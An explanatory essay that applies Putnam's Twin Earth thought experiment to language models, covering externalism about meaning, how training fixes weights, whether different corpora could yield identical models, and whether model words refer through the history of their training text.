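# Twin Earth and language models: what identical models trained in different environments mean by their words

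## What is the Twin Earth argument, and how does it apply to a language model?

Twin Earth is an imaginary planet in a thought experiment about what gives words their meaning. Its seas hold a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up, and its inhabitants call that liquid "water". The American philosopher Hilary Putnam described the planet in *Meaning and Reference* (1973) and at greater length in *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975). He argued that a person on Earth and an exact copy of that person on Twin Earth could mean different things by "water" even though nothing inside them differed.

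The same question arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns words mostly from text and stores what it learns as a long list of numbers, so two models can have exactly the same numbers. Suppose two models do, but one learned from text written on Earth and the other from text written on Twin Earth. Does "water" mean the same thing in the output of both?

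### Putnam's story

Putnam used the story to challenge two assumptions that he found throughout the traditional theory of meaning. Both rely on an old distinction between a term's extension and its intension. The extension is the set of things the term is true of, so the extension of "rabbit" is the set of rabbits. The intension is the concept that goes with the term. If every creature with a heart also has a kidney, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension but different intensions.

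One assumption was that knowing what a term means is just being in a particular psychological state. The other was that intension determines extension, so two terms with the same intension must apply to the same things. Together they imply that a speaker's psychological state determines what their words apply to.

Putnam calls a psychological state wide if it requires the existence of some individual besides the person who has it. Jealousy is wide in ordinary usage, because nobody can be jealous of a rival who does not exist. A narrow state requires the existence of no individual except the person who has it, and Putnam's argument concerns narrow states.

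Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is very much like Earth, where people even speak English. The liquid in its lakes and rain has a long, complicated formula that he shortens to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell XYZ from water, and it quenches thirst just as well. Travellers from Earth would at first suppose that "water" meant the same on both planets, but after analysing the liquid they would report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ. Travellers from Twin Earth would report that on Earth it means H2O.

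Putnam then moves the date back to about 1750, before either planet has the chemistry to tell the liquids apart. Oscar lives on Earth, and his counterpart, Twin Oscar, lives on Twin Earth. We can suppose that they are exact duplicates, down to their feelings and interior monologue, and that Twin Oscar believes the same things about the liquid he calls "water" that Oscar believes about water. Putnam holds that Oscar's word still applied to H2O in 1750, just as it did in 1950, and that Twin Oscar's applied to XYZ. Their scientists would have needed about fifty years to discover the difference.

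Putnam argues that "water" meant the same thing in 1750 as in 1850, against the objection that it once covered both liquids and chemists later narrowed it. His argument rests on how people introduce such words. Someone points at a glass and says "this liquid is called water". From then on, "water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, provided that the glass holds what the community normally calls "water". (The speaker does not intend the definition to stand if the glass turns out to hold gin.) Whether two samples are the same liquid is a theoretical question that may take any amount of research to settle. So an English speaker of 1750 who called a sample of XYZ "water" was mistaking one liquid for another, an error that a speaker of 1850 could avoid.

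This makes "water" a little like "I" or "here". When Putnam and his duplicate each think "I have a headache", each thinks about himself, although they conceive of themselves in the same way. On this account, "water" has a hidden component of the same sort, because it refers to whatever is the same liquid as the water around here.

The argument does not depend on chemistry. Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concept of an elm was the same as his concept of a beech. His word "elm" still applied only to elms, because some people in his community could tell the trees apart and the rest relied on them. He called this the division of linguistic labor. Traditional theory had therefore left out the community and the physical world, which both help determine what a word applies to.

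### The argument and its slogan

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Oscar and Twin Oscar are in the same narrow psychological state.
2. Oscar's word "water" applies to H2O, and Twin Oscar's word "water" applies to XYZ.
3. So a speaker's narrow psychological state does not settle what the speaker's words apply to.
4. Words that apply to different things differ in meaning.
5. So a speaker's narrow psychological state does not settle what the speaker's words mean.

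The conclusion about reference, in step 3, depends only on the story and Putnam's verdict on it. Reference is the relation between a word and what it picks out, and for "water", asking about reference amounts to asking about extension. The conclusion about meaning also depends on step 4, which a philosopher can reject. Putnam reports that David Lewis gave "water" the same intension on both planets, a rule that takes the speaker's situation into account and yields H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth.

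Putnam objects to that option by imagining that the Twin Earth pronunciation of "water" drifts until people there say "quaxel". "Water" and "quaxel" would then have the same meaning but name different liquids, and by the same reasoning "elm" as one person uses it might have the same meaning as "beech" as another uses it. He found this highly counterintuitive. But his objection is about how to use the word "meaning", and someone who sides with Lewis can accept the odd result. Both sides agree that the words refer to different liquids.

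Putnam summed up his view in the remark that "'meanings' just ain't in the head". As course notes from the University of Washington explain, he was attacking the thesis that something in the head entirely determines what words mean. This thesis doesn't require meanings themselves to be mental. Most traditional philosophers, by Putnam's account, did take concepts to be mental, but he aimed the argument equally at the German logician Gottlob Frege, who held that meanings are abstract objects that minds grasp.

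Putnam still thought that what is in a speaker's head contributes to meaning. He proposed to describe the meaning of a word by a list with at least four entries. For "water" the list gives its grammatical type (a mass noun), its general category (a natural kind, a liquid), a stereotype (colorless, transparent, tasteless, thirst-quenching) and its extension (H2O, give or take impurities). Every entry except the extension describes the competence of the individual speaker. The list for the Twin Earth word differs only in its extension, which is XYZ instead of H2O. Oscar and Twin Oscar therefore have the same competence with their words.

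The 1975 paper is mainly about words. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon extended the point to thoughts. When Oscar says "water quenches thirst", he expresses a belief that is true only if H2O quenches thirst, while Twin Oscar's belief is true only if XYZ does. On this view, the duplicates differ in what they believe as well as in what their words refer to.

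### Externalism, internalism, wide and narrow content

In philosophy, the content of a belief or sentence is what it represents as being the case. A person who believes that it is raining and a person who hopes that it is raining have different attitudes to the same content. Externalism about content is the view that content depends partly on the environment, history or community of the thinker or speaker. Internalism is the view that content depends only on what is inside the thinker or speaker.

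The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* explains the contrast with two medical examples. A mark on the skin is a mosquito bite only if a mosquito made it. A mark made by a surgeon would not be a bite, even if it matched one in every detail. Whether a person has cancer, however, depends on the state of the body alone, even if radiation from outside caused it. An internalist can therefore agree that the outside world causes our thoughts, as radiation can cause cancer, but denies that thoughts are like mosquito bites, which are what they are partly because of what caused them.

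Wide content is content that can differ between duplicates because their surroundings or histories differ. Two diners with identical glasses of water in front of them may each think "this one is mine". Their thoughts are about different glasses, so one may be right and the other wrong. Hardly anyone disputes that thoughts about a particular thing in front of the thinker have wide content. Philosophers disagree about whether general beliefs, such as the belief that water quenches thirst, also have it.

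Narrow content depends only on what is inside the thinker. *Mind and meaning* (Jackson and Rey, 1998) describes it as what individuals identical "from the skin in" would have in common across different environments. A plausible example is the thought that what will be, will be, since it is hard to imagine an environment in which an internal duplicate of someone thinking this would be thinking something else.

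Philosophers disagree about whether narrow content exists and how it relates to wide content, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* (2002). Some accept both kinds. They also disagree about externalism. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that the encyclopedia cites, 51.1 per cent accepted or leaned toward externalism, 20 per cent endorsed internalism, and the remaining 29 per cent gave some other answer.

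### How a language model learns

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe language models as systems that learn the statistical distribution of word sequences in a collection of texts, called a corpus, and can then generate new text from the same distribution. Before training, a program called a tokenizer splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each kind of token a number. The model receives only these numbers. If "water" is token 3,000, the model receives 3,000 wherever the word occurs, regardless of who wrote it or what liquid they were referring to.

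The model's task in training is to predict the next token. Given "she was thirsty and drank a glass of", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training then compares this prediction with the token that actually follows in the corpus. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, so a model that gave "water" a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of about 0.69, and one that gave it 0.01 incurs about 4.6. Over a corpus of N tokens, training tries to make the average penalty small:

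L = −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it)

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, and a large model has billions of them. The weights usually start out random. After each batch of text, the training procedure changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. Training stops after enough text, and from then on the weights are the same for every text the model reads. Activations are the numbers the model computes in going from a particular text to a prediction, so they change from one text to the next.

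The distributional hypothesis, an older idea from linguistics, explains why learning to predict text should teach a model anything about "water". Nunes and Antunes (2024) state it in *Machines of Meaning* as the claim that words in the same contexts tend to have similar meanings. "Water" appears near "river", "thirst" and "pour", and a model must learn such patterns to predict what comes next. The same patterns hold on Twin Earth, because people there do with XYZ what people here do with water.

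Many current models also train on images, and many use tools to search the web, run code or operate other software. The thought experiment leaves these out to isolate what a model can get from text. Photographs would give a model a connection to the liquid that does not run through anyone's words, even though a photograph of XYZ looks just like a photograph of water. Tools would go further by giving the two models different information. If each model could order a chemical analysis, for example, the one on Earth and the one on Twin Earth would get different results.

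### One set of weights, two planets

In the base case, engineers on Earth train a model on text written on Earth, and engineers on Twin Earth train a model with the same architecture (the fixed plan of its calculations) and the same tokenizer on text written on Twin Earth. Both runs end with the same weights, so the Earth model and the Twin Earth model are duplicates in the sense that matters here. Both corpora should predate modern chemistry, because present-day text would constantly mention H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Whether two such runs could really produce the same weights is a separate question, and for now we assume that they do.

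The two models therefore behave alike. For the same prompt, they compute the same activations and give every possible next token the same probability. If the Earth model completes a sentence with "water" 83 per cent of the time, so does the Twin Earth model. No one could tell which model is which by asking them questions.

Language models suit the argument better than people do in one respect. Oscar and Twin Oscar cannot strictly be duplicates, because a human body is about 60 per cent water and Twin Oscar's would have to contain XYZ instead. Philosophers usually agree to ignore this problem. It does not arise for models, because only their weights have to match, and weights are lists of numbers that can be exactly the same.

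Models suit the argument less well in another respect. Oscar drinks water and washes in it, and Putnam explains the reference of his word through someone who points at a glass. Neither model has pointed at anything. Any connection between the Earth model and H2O depends on the people who wrote its corpus and their dealings with the liquid. It is easy to establish that the two models are alike inside, but the claim that their words apply to different liquids therefore needs its own defence, because Putnam's defence was for speakers who live among the things they talk about.

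### Three questions about the pair

People who ask what the models mean by "water" may be asking what the words in the output refer to, what the model itself refers to (if anything), or what the model's internal states, especially its activations, represent.

Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a language model's words refer, and leave aside whether the model itself refers, which they call the question of speaker reference. A word and its speaker can refer to different things. If a party guest mistakes Anna for her sister Beth and says "Beth looks tired", the guest is talking about Anna, though the name refers to Beth. When a recorded announcement at a railway station names a city, the name refers to that city, though nobody would say the loudspeaker refers to anything. Someone might similarly think that a language model's sentences are about water, though the model itself isn't telling anyone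 anything.

A model's internal states raise a separate issue because they are not words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite research on BERT, an early language model from Google, in which the activations for an ambiguous word clustered by sense. Activations may therefore show whether an occurrence of "kiwi" concerns the fruit or the bird. But they could not show whether "water" concerns H2O or XYZ, because the Earth model and the Twin Earth model have identical activations for any given sentence. An externalist about representation may still think that identical activations represent different liquids on the two planets.

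These questions can have different answers. One can consistently hold that "water" in the Earth model's output refers to H2O, that the model itself refers to nothing, and that its activations, like the Twin Earth model's, represent only a clear, drinkable liquid.

All of this assumes that a model's words can refer, which some deny. Mandelkern and Linzen explain the denial with an example adapted from Putnam, in which ants walking through sand happen to leave a trail that looks like an English sentence. The ants have not said anything, and the marks that look like names do not name anyone. Sceptics think a language model's output is like the trail, because the model has only received strings of symbols and has had no contact with what they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen think this particular argument fails, since the strings in a corpus come from people who used them to refer, but they do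 not claim to have shown that models' words do refer.

If the sceptics are right, the words of the Earth model and the Twin Earth model don't refer to anything, so they cannot differ in what they refer to. A reader on Earth would still take the output to be about H2O, and a reader on Twin Earth would take it to be about XYZ, but that would be a difference between the readers. The question about internal states would remain, because a state inside a system can represent something without using words, as the level in a thermometer represents the temperature.

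## Could text from Earth and Twin Earth produce the same model?

The base case assumes that two training runs, one on each planet, end with exactly the same weights. That will happen if both runs start from the same training file and do the same arithmetic. It is much harder to see how people on two planets with different liquids would write the same file.

### Training as a function

A training run is a long calculation, and its result depends only on what goes into it. The inputs are the architecture, the starting weights, the file of tokens in the order in which the program reads it, a random seed, and the way the hardware does arithmetic. (A seed is a number from which a program generates a sequence of random-looking numbers. The same generator with the same seed always gives the same sequence.) Written as a function, this is

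final weights = T(architecture, starting weights, tokens in order, seed, arithmetic)

If engineers on Earth and Twin Earth supply the same five inputs, they get the same weights, because neither the planet nor the liquid drunk by the people who wrote the text is one of those inputs.

A model small enough to work out by hand shows the same thing. It predicts each word from the word before it, by counting pairs. Suppose Earth's whole corpus is three sentences: "the water is cold", "the water is clear" and "the rain is cold". "The" occurs three times, followed twice by "water" and once by "rain", so after "the" the model gives "water" a probability of 2/3 and "rain" 1/3. After "is", it gives "cold" 2/3 and "clear" 1/3. After "water" or "rain", it gives "is" a probability of 1. The average penalty, by the formula in the previous section, is about 0.42, and no model that looks back only one word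 can do better on this text.

Now suppose that people on Twin Earth wrote the same three sentences while looking at XYZ. The counts would be the same, so the probabilities would be too.

Shuffling the three sentences doesn't change the counting model, because the counts stay the same. A neural network changes its weights after every batch of text, and each change depends on the weights at that moment, so a different order gives a different result. With ordinary training software, the order can depend on how many processors share the work. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that the company Gensyn trained so that outsiders could check every step. Their program shuffles the documents using only the seed and fixed facts about the corpus, then cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens, so a laptop and a large cluster would go through the same windows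 in the same order.

Identical files produce identical weights if the other inputs match, but the shuffled sentences show that different files can too. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), a paper on making trained models forget particular data, proves that different datasets can produce the same neural network when training proceeds in small batches, and calls this forging. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes how a dishonest owner might swap one batch for another that leaves the model nearly unchanged, then deny ever having used the original. But someone has to construct such a batch on purpose. According to *The Measure of Deception* (2025), the batches that would work make up a vanishingly small fraction of all possible batches. Two planets that wrote different text would almost certainly not produce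 the same weights by chance.

### Could the two files match?

Text written today on Earth and Twin Earth would differ in much more than the formulas in chemistry textbooks. On Earth, plants release oxygen by splitting water, some rockets burn hydrogen and produce water vapour, and MRI scanners work mainly by detecting the hydrogen in the body's water. Writers on Twin Earth would have to explain all these things differently. They would not have the word "hydrogen", which French chemists coined in the 1780s from the Greek for "water-former".

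Putnam avoided the problem by setting his story in 1750. To avoid it, an English corpus would have to end around 1780. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn dates the discovery that water is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen to the Chemical Revolution of the 1780s, though he doubts that "water" in 1750 meant simply H2O.

Researchers have begun to train models only on historical text, partly to study the past without hindsight. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one called TypewriterLM and compares it with others on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. The last two rows show models trained on modern text.

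| Model | Period of its text | Weights (billions) | ARC-Easy score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1800–1875 | 1.22 | 30.3 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1837–1899 | 0.34 | 33.9 |
| GPT-1900 | up to 1900 | 3.29 | 36.7 |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 | 43.3 |
| Talkie-1930 | up to 1930 | 13 | 55.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | up to 2019 | 1.55 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | up to 2025 | 4 | 77.4 |

None of the historical models would work for Twin Earth, because all of them learned from text written after the 1780s. TypewriterLM's corpus goes back to 1700 and has about 54 billion tokens, but most date from 1800 to 1900. A 1780 cutoff would remove most of a corpus that is already small compared with the roughly 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model.

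A model trained on the remaining text would be weak, but it might be good enough. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a model with 774 million weights trained on 26.5 billion tokens of books published between 1880 and 1914. Its continuations were less coherent than those of GPT-4o, a far larger modern model, but closer to period style than a modern model's. "Water" is a common word, and Putnam required only that Oscar have an ordinary speaker's grasp of it, which a weak model could probably manage.

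The right cutoff date also depends on the language. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a classical Chinese model with a knowledge cutoff, which its name suggests is 1840. Western chemistry mostly reached Chinese readers after that date, so a Chinese corpus could extend decades later than an English one without mentioning what water is made of.

Selecting books by date doesn't reliably exclude later text, because digital copies of old books often contain modern additions. Luo and colleagues had to remove library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses, and they say that removing every trace of later text remains difficult. An earlier model trained on London text from 1800 to 1875 still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google", and Talkie-1930 correctly named the American president of 1936. In the Twin Earth case, a library stamp doesn't matter if both files contain it, but a modern editor's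 footnote about H2O would make the files differ.

The engineers are a related problem because they need computers, so they must live long after 1780, by which time chemistry on the two planets has diverged. Engineers on both planets would have to choose the same old books and transcribe them with the same errors. They should also leave out the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. In that stage of TypewriterLM's training, Luo and colleagues limited the example answers to words from the relevant historical passage and a short list of function words. But Claude Opus, a modern model from Anthropic, wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, and Twin Earth's Claude Opus would have learned from text about XYZ.

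Another way to make the two planets' texts match is to keep modern text and have Twin Earth's chemists write "H2O" for XYZ. The letters are only labels, so nothing prevents this. But Kuhn points out that nobody can use one chemical term without being able to use a great many others. Earth's textbooks also say that H2O contains two atoms of hydrogen and one of oxygen, that 18 grams of water contain 2 grams of hydrogen, and that oxygen rusts iron. For the texts to match, Twin Earth's words "hydrogen", "oxygen" and "atom" would need different meanings too, and its experiments would have to give the same numbers as ours. XYZ could then differ from water only in some respect that nobody on either planet had yet measured. A philosopher can stipulate such a liquid, and modern corpora could then match. The present day would then be like 1750 in Putnam's thought experiment, and some future science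 would tell the liquids apart.

Filtering is the least promising option, because deleting every document that mentions what water is made of would leave other differences in the text. Once chemists on the two planets get different results, they have different careers, found different companies and appear in different news stories, and these differences turn up in documents with no chemistry in them.

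The usual version of the thought experiment avoids these problems by stipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Twin Earth as identical to Earth molecule for molecule, except for certain parts of nature, with an exact duplicate of every inhabitant. Duplicate authors who lead the same lives will write the same books. The language-model version relies on this stipulation far more than Putnam did, because he compared two speakers, while even a small corpus has thousands of authors.

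### Bodies that contain the liquid

Oscar's body contains water and Twin Oscar's contains XYZ, so they are not exact duplicates. The same is true of everyone who wrote the Earth corpus and their twins. The philosopher David Chalmers accepts this point about Oscar and Twin Oscar in *Twenty-First Excursus*, and instead defines twins as having the same conscious experiences and the same functional organization. Two people have the same functional organization if the parts of one correspond to the parts of the other, and corresponding parts change state in the same way in response to inputs and to one another. If XYZ does in Twin Oscar's cells what water does in Oscar's, the two can be twins in this sense even though their molecules differ.

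Authors affect a model only through the text they write, so Twin Earth's authors could differ from Earth's in any way that didn't change the text.

The problem does not arise for models. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) imagines two physically identical thinkers, one on each planet, that process only text.

### Could another liquid behave like water?

Kuhn had a more basic complaint about Twin Earth. A substance with a long, complicated formula would, he says, be too heavy to evaporate at ordinary temperatures, so it could not fall as rain. Travellers who found seas of XYZ ought to report home that something was badly wrong with chemical theory, which would matter far more than the meaning of a word. Chemistry lets us work out a liquid's everyday properties from its structure, at least in principle, so we should expect a liquid with a different structure to differ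 in freezing point, density and much else.

Heavy water shows how hard it is to find a close match for water. It looks like ordinary water, but each of its hydrogen atoms has an extra neutron. It freezes at 3.8 °C, boils at 101.4 °C and is about a tenth denser, and animals die when it replaces a large share of the water in their bodies. Suppose that people could nevertheless live on a planet with seas of it. If they set their thermometers by it, as Celsius did by water, they would also write that water freezes at 0 degrees and boils at 100, but they would give a healthy person's temperature as 34 degrees instead of 37.

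Chalmers agrees that Twin Earth may be impossible under the laws of nature, but his definition requires only that it be possible in the widest sense, which includes worlds with other laws. This is a fair reply to the claim that a speaker's inner state fixes what their words refer to in every possible world, since a single possible exception would make that claim false. It does not answer the weaker claim that inner states fix reference under the actual laws of nature.

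That claim needs an example that could really occur, and "jade" is a better one than "water". Jewellers use the name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which mineralogists told apart only in the nineteenth century. If one community had only jadeite and another had only nephrite, their poems and price lists might well read the same.

Two corpora can also match more easily than two worlds, because most of what happens to a liquid is never written down. XYZ has to agree with water only in the respects that people recorded, and only as precisely as they recorded them. The three-sentence corpus above would be the same if Twin Earth's seas were heavy water, or even gin. A longer and more detailed corpus rules out more of these liquids. A model trained on a corpus that is easy to match therefore learns little about water.

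### Why the same file rarely gives the same weights

Even if engineers on both planets have the same file, they will probably get different weights, as would two teams on Earth. This is because computers store numbers with a fixed count of binary digits and round the result after each addition, so a total can depend on which numbers are added first. The number 0.1 has no exact finite form in binary, just as 1/3 has none in decimal. In the standard 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6.

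Training consists largely of very long sums. Donaghy and colleagues explain that a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI training, may split a sum across thousands of lanes and combine the partial results in a pattern specific to the hardware. *Hawkeye* (2026) distinguishes discrepancies caused by software adding in a different order from those caused by differences in chip design. Either way, the next step of training starts from slightly different weights, and the differences can build up.

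Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, measured how changing the GPU layout affects Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with about 8 billion weights. Repeating a training run on two GPUs gave the same result bit for bit. Running it on four GPUs, with everything else the same, gave a different loss, and the change of layout altered some of the model's predictions even before training began. It altered 18 times as many predicted tokens in a 4-bit number format as in a common 16-bit one. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) cites a case where repeating a training run on a different platform changed the accuracy by 2.9 per cent.

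The same hardware can thus repeat its own results under the right settings. AMD's guide *Determinism and reproducibility* says that the same seed, configuration, hardware and software will produce the same course of training, and it treats exact agreement in every bit as a separate, stricter goal. Getting the same bits from different hardware is harder, and Donaghy and colleagues reserve the word "reproducibility" for it. If Twin Earth's engineers had built exactly the same machines as Earth's, they would only need to get the same bits from identical hardware.

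There are now at least two ways to get the harder kind. One is to fix the order of every sum. *Verde* (2025) introduced a software library, RepOps, that does this, and Donaghy and colleagues used it to train OPEN-1B, which has 1.61 billion weights. They also had to settle details such as whether a multiplication followed by an addition rounds once or twice, and how to handle numbers very close to zero. Anyone can replay a single step on an ordinary computer and check that every bit agrees. A full replay on one machine would take too long, so the plan is for many people to check different steps. Rhyner and colleagues report that this kind of replay takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary 16-bit training.

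Rhyner and colleagues instead made the sums exact. A sum with no rounding along the way comes out the same in any order. Their method checks whether the chip's normal addition was already exact and redoes it when the check can't confirm this. In runs of 200 steps, chips from AMD and NVIDIA produced identical weights, though each step took 11.8 to 60.5 per cent longer on the larger inputs they tried. Two hundred steps is a short run, and OPEN-1B is small by current standards. But engineers can clearly get exact agreement if they accept slower training, and some have practical reasons to want it. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues use bit-by-bit comparison to find bugs in the training of large commercial models.

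### Different weights, same function

Two models can also have different weights and compute exactly the same thing. In a simple layer, each unit multiplies its inputs by some weights, adds a constant, applies a fixed function σ and multiplies the result by an output weight. The layer then adds up what its units produce. With one input and two units, a layer might compute

f(x) = 2σ(3x + 1) + 5σ(4x − 2)

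Swapping the two units gives 5σ(4x − 2) + 2σ(3x + 1), which has the same value as before for every x. But the stored list of numbers changes from 3, 1, 2, 4, −2, 5 to 4, −2, 5, 3, 1, 2. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general formula. It also describes a second kind of change. For some choices of σ, doubling a unit's incoming weights and constant and halving its output weight doesn't change the result.

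A layer of only ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each of the many layers of this kind can change its order independently of the rest, as *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) notes. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) shows that the same goes for attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier tokens. Every large model therefore has an enormous number of equivalents with different weights. (On a real computer, the reordered sums may round differently, so the equivalence is exact only in exact arithmetic.)

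### How alike do the models have to be?

The Twin Earth argument needs two models with no internal difference that could explain why their words refer to different things. The simplest case is two models with identical weights. A model and a reordered copy, which differ only in how their units are numbered, would also work. Each unit in one has a counterpart in the other that behaves the same way, so the two models have the same functional organization in Chalmers's sense.

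The base case requires the two models to have the same weights, not just the same behaviour, because two networks might assign the same probability to every token through different calculations. Someone who thinks that meaning depends on how a system works internally could then attribute a difference in reference to the difference in calculation.

Two training runs on the same file can produce slightly different models if, for example, they use different numbers of GPUs. Such near-duplicates are good enough for most purposes. Because they are not exact duplicates, an internalist can still say that what is inside them settles what their words refer to. But two runs on Earth differ in the same way, and nobody would conclude that "water" refers to different liquids in the two resulting models. If the Earth model and the Twin Earth model differ only by rounding, the difference has nothing to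 do with which planet the text came from, and it is hard to see how it could decide between H2O and XYZ. Exact arithmetic would remove the rounding differences for anyone who requires a perfect match.

The text itself would lead models trained on today's writing from Earth and Twin Earth to give different answers about what water consists of. An internalist could then say that their words refer to different liquids because the models have learned different things about them, and the Twin Earth argument could not rule out this explanation. The argument therefore works better with a poor model trained on text from before 1780 than with an excellent one trained on text from 2026.

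## What do the two models' words refer to if history fixes reference?

The Earth model and the Twin Earth model are the same inside, so if their words refer to different liquids, the difference must come from something outside them. The obvious candidate is the history of their training text. The people on Earth who wrote about "water" had been drinking H2O all their lives, while those on Twin Earth had been drinking XYZ. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this kind of history may be enough for a language model's words to refer.

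### Referring to something you know almost nothing about

Their main example is a student called Luke, who has seen the name "Peano" only once, in the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke believes the sentence and texts a friend that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano because his use of it goes back, through the article and a long line of earlier writers, to Peano himself. Luke doesn't know this history, and he couldn't tell Peano and Gödel apart. His only real belief about Peano fits Gödel, so if a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, his message would be about Gödel and would be true. But the message is plainly false, so it must be about Peano.

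Luke also believes that people in Peano's day called him "Peano". This belief does pick out Peano, but Luke's word would refer to him even if it were false. Adapting an argument by the American philosopher Saul Kripke, Mandelkern and Linzen suppose that both men's contemporaries knew them as "Georg Kreisel" and that later generations gave them the names we use. Luke would then be wrong about what people called Peano, but he would still be referring to Peano.

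An ant trail that happens to look like an English sentence has no such history, even if it matches Luke's message letter for letter. Now suppose that a language model trains on the sentence Luke read and produces "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". If Luke differed from the ants because he knew about Peano or had met him, the model would belong with the ants. But Luke had almost no knowledge or experience of Peano, so these don't explain how he managed to refer to him. Luke differs from the ants because of his word's history, which the model's word shares.

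On this view, the history of the strings in a corpus can determine what they refer to, even though that history leaves no trace in the model's weights. Similarly, whether a bump is a mosquito bite depends on what caused it and not just on how it looks.

### What the argument leaves open

Luke's word has the right history because he belongs to a community that uses it. For Mandelkern and Linzen, the main question is whether a model belongs to that community too. Chatbots such as ChatGPT take part in conversations in mostly ordinary ways, which is evidence that they belong.

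Someone might object that a member of the community must be able to draw the usual inferences, for example that if something is an elm, it is a tree. This shouldn't be hard for a model, because such inferences connect words with other words, and a model learns those connections from text.

Intentions are a bigger problem. Kripke thought that someone who learns a name from another person must intend to use it for the same thing. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has started a new use of the name. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that speakers rarely think "I am using this word as my community does", so the intention can't be that explicit. It might be implicit, like the intentions we credit to small children. They say it is an open question whether a model has even that kind of intention.

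They end with Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen on which he can read and send text. If Izzy learned to write competently about Peano, most people would say that he was referring to Peano. The example is good evidence that a lack of sight and touch doesn't prevent reference. It doesn't help much with intentions, though, because Izzy is human and we naturally assume that he has them.

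Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion about his identical text-only thinkers, one on each planet. A thinker with no senses and no language input could think about water only under a description, such as "the stuff with these features". Once it reads sentences written by people who have dealt with water, it can think about water itself, much as we can think about politicians we know only from the newspapers. So the thinker on Earth refers to H2O and the one on Twin Earth refers to XYZ.

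Chalmers stipulates that these beings think and understand, but people dispute whether language models do. His conclusion about models is therefore conditional. "If language models can refer at all", there is no obvious reason why what they refer to couldn't depend on the environment in the same way. Someone who grants that models' words refer could still reject this conclusion, but would need to explain how the words of two identical models could refer to the same thing when their training texts were about different liquids.

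### When each model would be right

If the condition holds and history fixes reference, the two models differ in which of their sentences are true. One example is the sentence "There is water in this glass". Neither model can see a glass, but a user can mention one by writing "I have just filled a glass. What is in it?" If a model answers with the example sentence, "this glass" refers to the glass the user mentioned.

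| | Said of a glass of H2O | Said of a glass of XYZ |
|---|---|---|
| Earth model | true | false |
| Twin Earth model | false | true |

The two models are equally likely to give this answer. If a user on Earth asks both models about the same glass of H2O and both give this answer, one answer is true and the other is false. The error arises because "water" in the false answer refers to a liquid that isn't in the glass, not because of any fault in the model.

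Both models are right as long as each stays on its home planet, where every glass of "water" holds the local liquid. Many other sentences would not reveal the difference on either planet. For example, "Water quenches thirst" is true from either model, because H2O and XYZ both quench thirst. If sceptics are right that models' words don't refer at all, all four entries in the table are wrong, because the sentence being evaluated is neither true nor false.

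### Four things that could fix the referent

So far, "history" has meant the history of the training text. But the designers who trained the model, the user talking to it, and the place where the conversation happens might each also help fix what a word refers to. In the base case this makes no difference, because the Earth model's authors, designers and users all live on Earth, surrounded by H2O.

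The candidates for what fixes reference can give different answers if someone moves the model. Suppose engineers on Earth send the Earth model's weights to Twin Earth, where a local user fills a glass with XYZ and asks about it. If the training text's authors or the model's designers fix what "water" refers to, it refers to H2O. If the user or the place does, it refers to XYZ. When the user is a visitor from Earth, the user's history favors H2O but the place still favors XYZ. When engineers on Twin Earth train a model on Earth's books for use at home, the authors' history favors H2O and the designers' favors XYZ.

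| What fixes the referent | Earth model on Twin Earth, local user | Earth model on Twin Earth, visitor from Earth | Trained on Earth's books by Twin Earth engineers, used at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of the text | H2O | H2O | H2O |
| Designers | H2O | H2O | XYZ |
| User | XYZ | H2O | XYZ |
| Place of use | XYZ | XYZ | XYZ |

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) discusses a real-world version of the move. A neural network in Oslo learns to recognise photographs of ducks, and someone emails a copy to a computer in Austin. Cappelen and Dever ask whether the copy's outputs are also about ducks. They think questions like this may have no answer until the people who use such systems settle on one. The answer matters little in Austin, since Texas has ducks too, but on Twin Earth it determines whether the model's statement about the glass is true.

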